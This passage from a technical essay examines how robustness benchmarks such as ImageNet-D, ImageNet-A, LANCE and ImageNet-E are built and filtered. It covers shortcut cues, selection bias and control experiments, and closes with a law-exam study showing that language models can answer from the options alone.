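Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet18 on ImageNet and generated images that the surrogates had classified correctly. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy with extra ImageNet photographs instead of the generated ones. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Extra training pictures | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.68 | 21.51 | 8.60 |
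| ImageNet photographs | 59.78 | 24.78 | 10.40 |
| Generated pictures | 56.56 | 26.12 | 27.86 |

Training on the generated pictures more than tripled accuracy on ImageNet-D, while training on the photographs hardly helped. One explanation is that the generated pictures weakened shortcuts. Their pool combines every object with hundreds of settings, so a network trained on it gains little by using the setting to guess the object.

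Another explanation is that the network adapted to generated pictures. The same diffusion model made the training and test pictures, using the same objects and the same list of backgrounds, textures and materials. A network could learn how Stable Diffusion typically draws a ladle and do better on ImageNet-D without relying any less on backgrounds.

ObjectNet helps separate the two explanations because it consists of real photographs. The generated pictures raised accuracy there by 4.61 points and extra ImageNet photographs raised it by 3.27, so the advantage of generated pictures was only 1.34 points, compared with 17.46 on ImageNet-D. Most of the improvement didn't carry over to photographs, which suggests that familiarity with generated pictures accounts for much of it. The comparison isn't exact, since ObjectNet's photographs also show objects from odd angles, and relying less on background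 shortcuts wouldn't help much with those.

Fine-tuning a third copy of the network on the same number of generated pictures of the same objects, all in their usual settings, would give a clearer answer. If this copy also reached about 28% on ImageNet-D, the varied backgrounds had contributed nothing. Leaving half of the backgrounds out of the training pictures would test whether the network had merely learned the particular scenes it was trained on.

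### Cropping and zooming ImageNet-A

Researchers can't redraw ImageNet-A's photographs, but they can cut away the background. In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) suspected that backgrounds explained many classifier failures on these photographs. They ran a ResNeXt50 classifier on 100 of them and used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the classifier's answer. In about 70% of the mistakes, the highlighted area didn't overlap the object. For example, the classifier labelled a stingray "volcano" with 88% confidence, based largely on what surrounded it.

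Ten volunteers then drew a box around the object in each photograph, skipping 127 that showed several kinds of object or that they couldn't recognise. The table gives percentage accuracy on the whole photographs and on the crops.

| Model | Whole photograph | Crop |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.00 | 25.17 |
| ResNeXt101 | 5.85 | 34.80 |
| SE-ResNeXt101 | 14.17 | 38.03 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.09 | 49.29 |
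| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.73 | 59.63 |

ResNet-50 starts at zero because it was used in the filter, so almost any change to the photographs could only raise its score. The rise for EfficientNet-B7 is more informative, because that network was not used in the filtering and already classified more than a third of the photographs correctly. Photographs were also less likely to pass the filter by luck than in ImageNet-D, because Hendrycks and colleagues discarded any photograph that a surrogate classified correctly in even one of ten crops. Still, a proper control would reframe each photograph without removing much background and measure how much accuracy rises from that alone.

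Cropping also enlarges the object, because the classifier stretches every input to a fixed size. To separate this effect from that of removing background, Li and colleagues sorted the crops by size and gave them to ResNet-50 at roughly their scale in the original photograph. Accuracy was 16.94%, about two-thirds of the accuracy with enlarged crops. Doubling the scale raised it to 27.03%. Both the background and the size of the object therefore affect accuracy.

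An object detector produced a similar gain without human help. The detector, built on ResNeXt101, scored 22.31% on the uncropped photographs, compared with 7.43% for the ordinary classifier at the same input size.

Not all of this is evidence of shortcuts. Li and colleagues describe ImageNet-A's backgrounds as unusual, cluttered or large. A photograph of a stingray on the shore tests whether the classifier depends on water. But a photograph of a dog beside a basketball may have two reasonable labels, and a fox that fills 1% of the frame may be too small to recognise. Cropping removes all three problems, so we can't tell from the gains which one caused the failures.

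Many of the objects are also hard without their backgrounds. Li and colleagues made another test from 3,286 photographs by discarding those whose crops ResNet-50 could classify and trimming the backgrounds of the rest. EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp classified 49.57% of them correctly, up from 35.48% before trimming. Two trained people scored 79.5% and 76.7% on a sample of 600. The gap between the network and people must have causes other than the backgrounds, such as unusual poses or partly hidden objects.

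In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tried a simpler change, enlarging each photograph and keeping only the centre, without using any information about where the object was. Accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 0.09% to 14.58% for ResNet-50, and from 9.64% to 24.69% for ViT-B/32, a transformer that was not a surrogate. The objects tend to be near the middle, so a classifier can improve on ImageNet-A just by focusing on the centre.

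Zooming in didn't help CLIP. Taesiri and colleagues suggest that CLIP needs some background to recognise an object and struggles with tight crops. Background can be useful evidence as well as a misleading cue, so removing it may lower a model's accuracy for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

They also gave each model 324 crops of every photograph, at 36 scales and 9 positions, and counted a photograph as solved if the model got any crop right. ResNet-50 solved 66.68% of ImageNet-A this way, but ImageNet-A has only 200 classes, so 324 independent random guesses would include the right one about 80% of the time. The single centre zoom is much better evidence because it gives the model only one attempt.

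The 324 crops were more useful as a filter. To build ImageNet-Hard, Taesiri and colleagues collected images from several existing tests that CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified in every crop, and kept 10,980 after people checked doubtful labels. The filter rules out failures that a better crop would have fixed, but it doesn't make the remaining failures less specific to CLIP. A version of the same model that takes larger images scored 2.02% on the finished test, while the far weaker AlexNet scored 7.34%.

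### Edits that nobody selected for failure

Editing a photograph to change the cue can alter less of the rest of the picture than redrawing the whole image. If the researcher tests the model on all the edited photographs, including those it gets right, selection doesn't inflate the drop in accuracy. The editing software can still damage the picture, so the best studies also run each photograph through the software without requesting a change, to check for this.

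*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) started with ImageNet photographs from 15 classes for which classifiers are known to rely heavily on context. One model captioned each photograph, and a language model changed one detail of the caption, such as the background, an accompanying object or an adjective. Stable Diffusion then edited the photograph to match the new caption while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For example, it changed the huskies pulling a dog sled to schnauzers, and a ResNet-50 no longer recognised the sled.

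*ImageNet-E* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used 4,352 photographs of animals with each animal's outline marked. A diffusion model altered the background and blended it with the original animal. Some backgrounds became simpler, others more complex, and others were replaced at random. One version steered the background towards fooling a classifier.

The table compares the drops in accuracy, in percentage points. The control column shows the drop from processing the photographs without a deliberate change.

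| Test and model | Control | Changed pictures |
|---|---|---|
| LANCE, ResNet-50 | 0.0 | 5.8 |
| LANCE, CLIP | 0.4 | 8.0 |
| ImageNet-E, more complex background, ResNet-50 | 1.97 | 13.35 |
| ImageNet-E, more complex background, CLIP | 4.88 | 15.28 |
| ImageNet-E, background steered to fool, ResNet-50 | 1.97 | 29.92 |
| ImageNet-D, CLIP ViT-B/16 | none | 46.05 |
| ImageNet-D, ResNet101 | none | 55.02 |

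Without selection, the changes lowered accuracy by between 4.2 points (a ConvNeXt on LANCE) and about 15 points. On ImageNet-E, more complex backgrounds lowered accuracy by an average of 9.23 points across models. Steering the background to fool a classifier more than doubled the drop for ResNet-50, even though the animal stayed the same. The drops on ImageNet-D are even larger. Its settings may be stranger than those in the edited images, but CLIP's high accuracy on the unfiltered pool suggests that strangeness isn't the main reason.

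Even the small drops may overstate the effect of the cue. People judged that 95% of LANCE's edited pictures still matched their label. If the other 5% were mislabelled, they could account for up to 4 points of ResNet-50's 5.8-point drop. An edit can remove the labelled object by accident, as when one turned a typewriter into a stapler in a photograph labelled "space bar".

Other parts of these methods make the reported accuracy drops smaller. Vendrow and colleagues used CLIP to discard generated pictures that didn't seem to show the right object and setting. About 80% of the pictures of objects on grass passed, but only 48% of those in the rain did. Some of the discarded pictures were probably valid but hard, so the true effect of rain could be larger than reported.

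ImageNet-E also shows that a "neutral" background may itself affect accuracy. Simplifying the background lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 7.3 points, compared with 1.97 points in the control. The network may have lost helpful context, or the edit may have left traces that the control did not. A similar effect in the redrawing experiment would make the neutral pictures harder and hide part of the accuracy drop caused by the strange backgrounds. Using several neutral backgrounds would reduce this risk.

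Changes to things other than the background had larger effects. Shrinking the animal to 5% of the picture lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 21.26 points. A filter that keeps misclassified pictures will therefore collect pictures of small objects as well as pictures with misleading backgrounds, unless the builder controls for size.

Li and colleagues then ran the reverse experiment, randomly replacing the backgrounds of 8,781 ImageNet photographs while training a ResNet-50. Its accuracy rose from 77.5% to 79.0% on ImageNet and from 6.5% to 9.4% on ImageNet-A. These gains are much smaller than the ResNet18's 19 points on ImageNet-D, but they appeared on ordinary photographs, so familiarity with generated images can't explain them.

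Recent studies with a fair comparison also find modest effects. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) found a 6.6-point drop when objects were put on the hardest backgrounds instead of random ones. Sivakumar and colleagues found drops of 2 to 12 points, depending on what their generated images added.

*VLTEST* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) extends this kind of control to models that answer questions about images. It changes both the picture and the wording of the question, and counts a joint failure only if the model handles each change on its own. The image software can alter colours or small details even when it makes no deliberate change, so all four versions (no change, picture only, wording only and both) use pictures that have passed through it. On three recent models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method found 112 to 250 such failures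 per 1,000 joint tests.

Those figures aren't comparable with the drops in the table, because Duan and colleagues search for failures. They also start only with questions the model answers correctly, which reverses the usual selection problem. A model that was right partly by luck may go wrong after any change, even one that shouldn't matter.

Their results show why a failure may not have a single cause. For models that output a confidence score for each answer, only 16.5% of the joint failures depended on an interaction between picture and wording. In the rest, each change moved the model partway towards the wrong answer, and the two together caused the failure. Similarly, a small bench in a pool might fool a classifier that can recognise a small bench elsewhere or a larger bench in a pool. Someone who changed only the background or only the size would attribute the failure to whichever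 one they changed.

### Filtering on the cue

A builder can also remove only the images that a model can classify from the shortcut cue alone, rather than every image that a surrogate gets right. To test for a background shortcut, the builder would cover the object and run a model on what remains. If the model still names the object correctly, the background is enough to identify it, and the builder removes the image.

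In the earlier example, 900 of the 1,000 cow pictures show pasture. Removing every picture that a background-only model labels "cow" because it detects pasture would leave 100. On those, a target model that detects grass would score 0%, while one that recognises 95% of cows by shape, on any background, would still score 95%. A failure filter would have removed most of the pictures that the shape-based model could recognise, along with those whose background revealed the answer.

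A low score on a test set built with a cue-only filter is easier to interpret, because the filter doesn't select for small, hidden or mislabelled cows. AFLite is less specific, since its classifiers can also use a question's meaning. But a cue-only filter can remove only the cues its model can use.

The Ukrainian law exam study from August 2026 clearly tests that weakness. Ovcharov removed the questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, with the question text hidden, Haiku scored 20.4%, but GPT-5.6 still scored 51.5%. One question in the exam asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The right option is to perform "minor everyday transactions", and one wrong option replaces "minor" with "various", which isn't legal language. A model that knows the legal code could reject that option without reading the question.

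Giveaways were concentrated in a minority of the questions. Without seeing the question, Haiku chose the right answer in all eight random orders of the options for 1,419 questions. Random guessing would be expected to do this for fewer than one.

Ovcharov checked several other explanations for scores above chance. One is that some models pick certain answer positions more often than others. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% with the question hidden because it chose A 92% of the time, and A was right in 29% of the questions. Position explained almost none of GPT-5.6's above-chance score. When Ovcharov moved the right option to each of the four positions, the model still averaged 50% on a sample of 400 questions. An older model, Nova Pro, averaged 27%, close to guessing.

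The models might also have memorised the exam, which had been public since July 2024. To test this, Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked three models to reproduce it, since its wording can't be worked out from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%. But with the question hidden, neither model did better on the items whose wrong option it could reproduce, so memory doesn't seem to explain their success.

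Rewriting the wrong options didn't solve the problem either. Accuracy with the question hidden fell to 16.8%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the options still carried information. A model could now beat guessing by avoiding whichever option looked right. LEXam, another set of law questions, didn't have this cue because its options, such as "i and iii", only refer to statements in the question. Models shown only those options did no better than chance.

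GPT-5.6's 51.5% shows that the options still contain a usable cue, but not that the model relies on it when it can read the question. On a sample of the kept questions, it scored 95.8% with the question visible, and it may have reached most of those answers by legal reasoning. Testing this would require changing the cue but not the question, for instance by rewording a wrong option until it sounds like real law, and checking whether the model's answers change. Similarly, an image model that can guess "cow" from an empty field may still recognise a cow on a beach.

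Builders can at least measure how much each target model relies on the cue, instead of relying on one surrogate. For a text test, they can publish each model's ordinary score alongside its score with the question hidden. For an image test, they can cover the object and score each model on the background alone. Ovcharov added five more models this way in November 2026 and found that two of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, could still use the cue that the filter was meant to remove.
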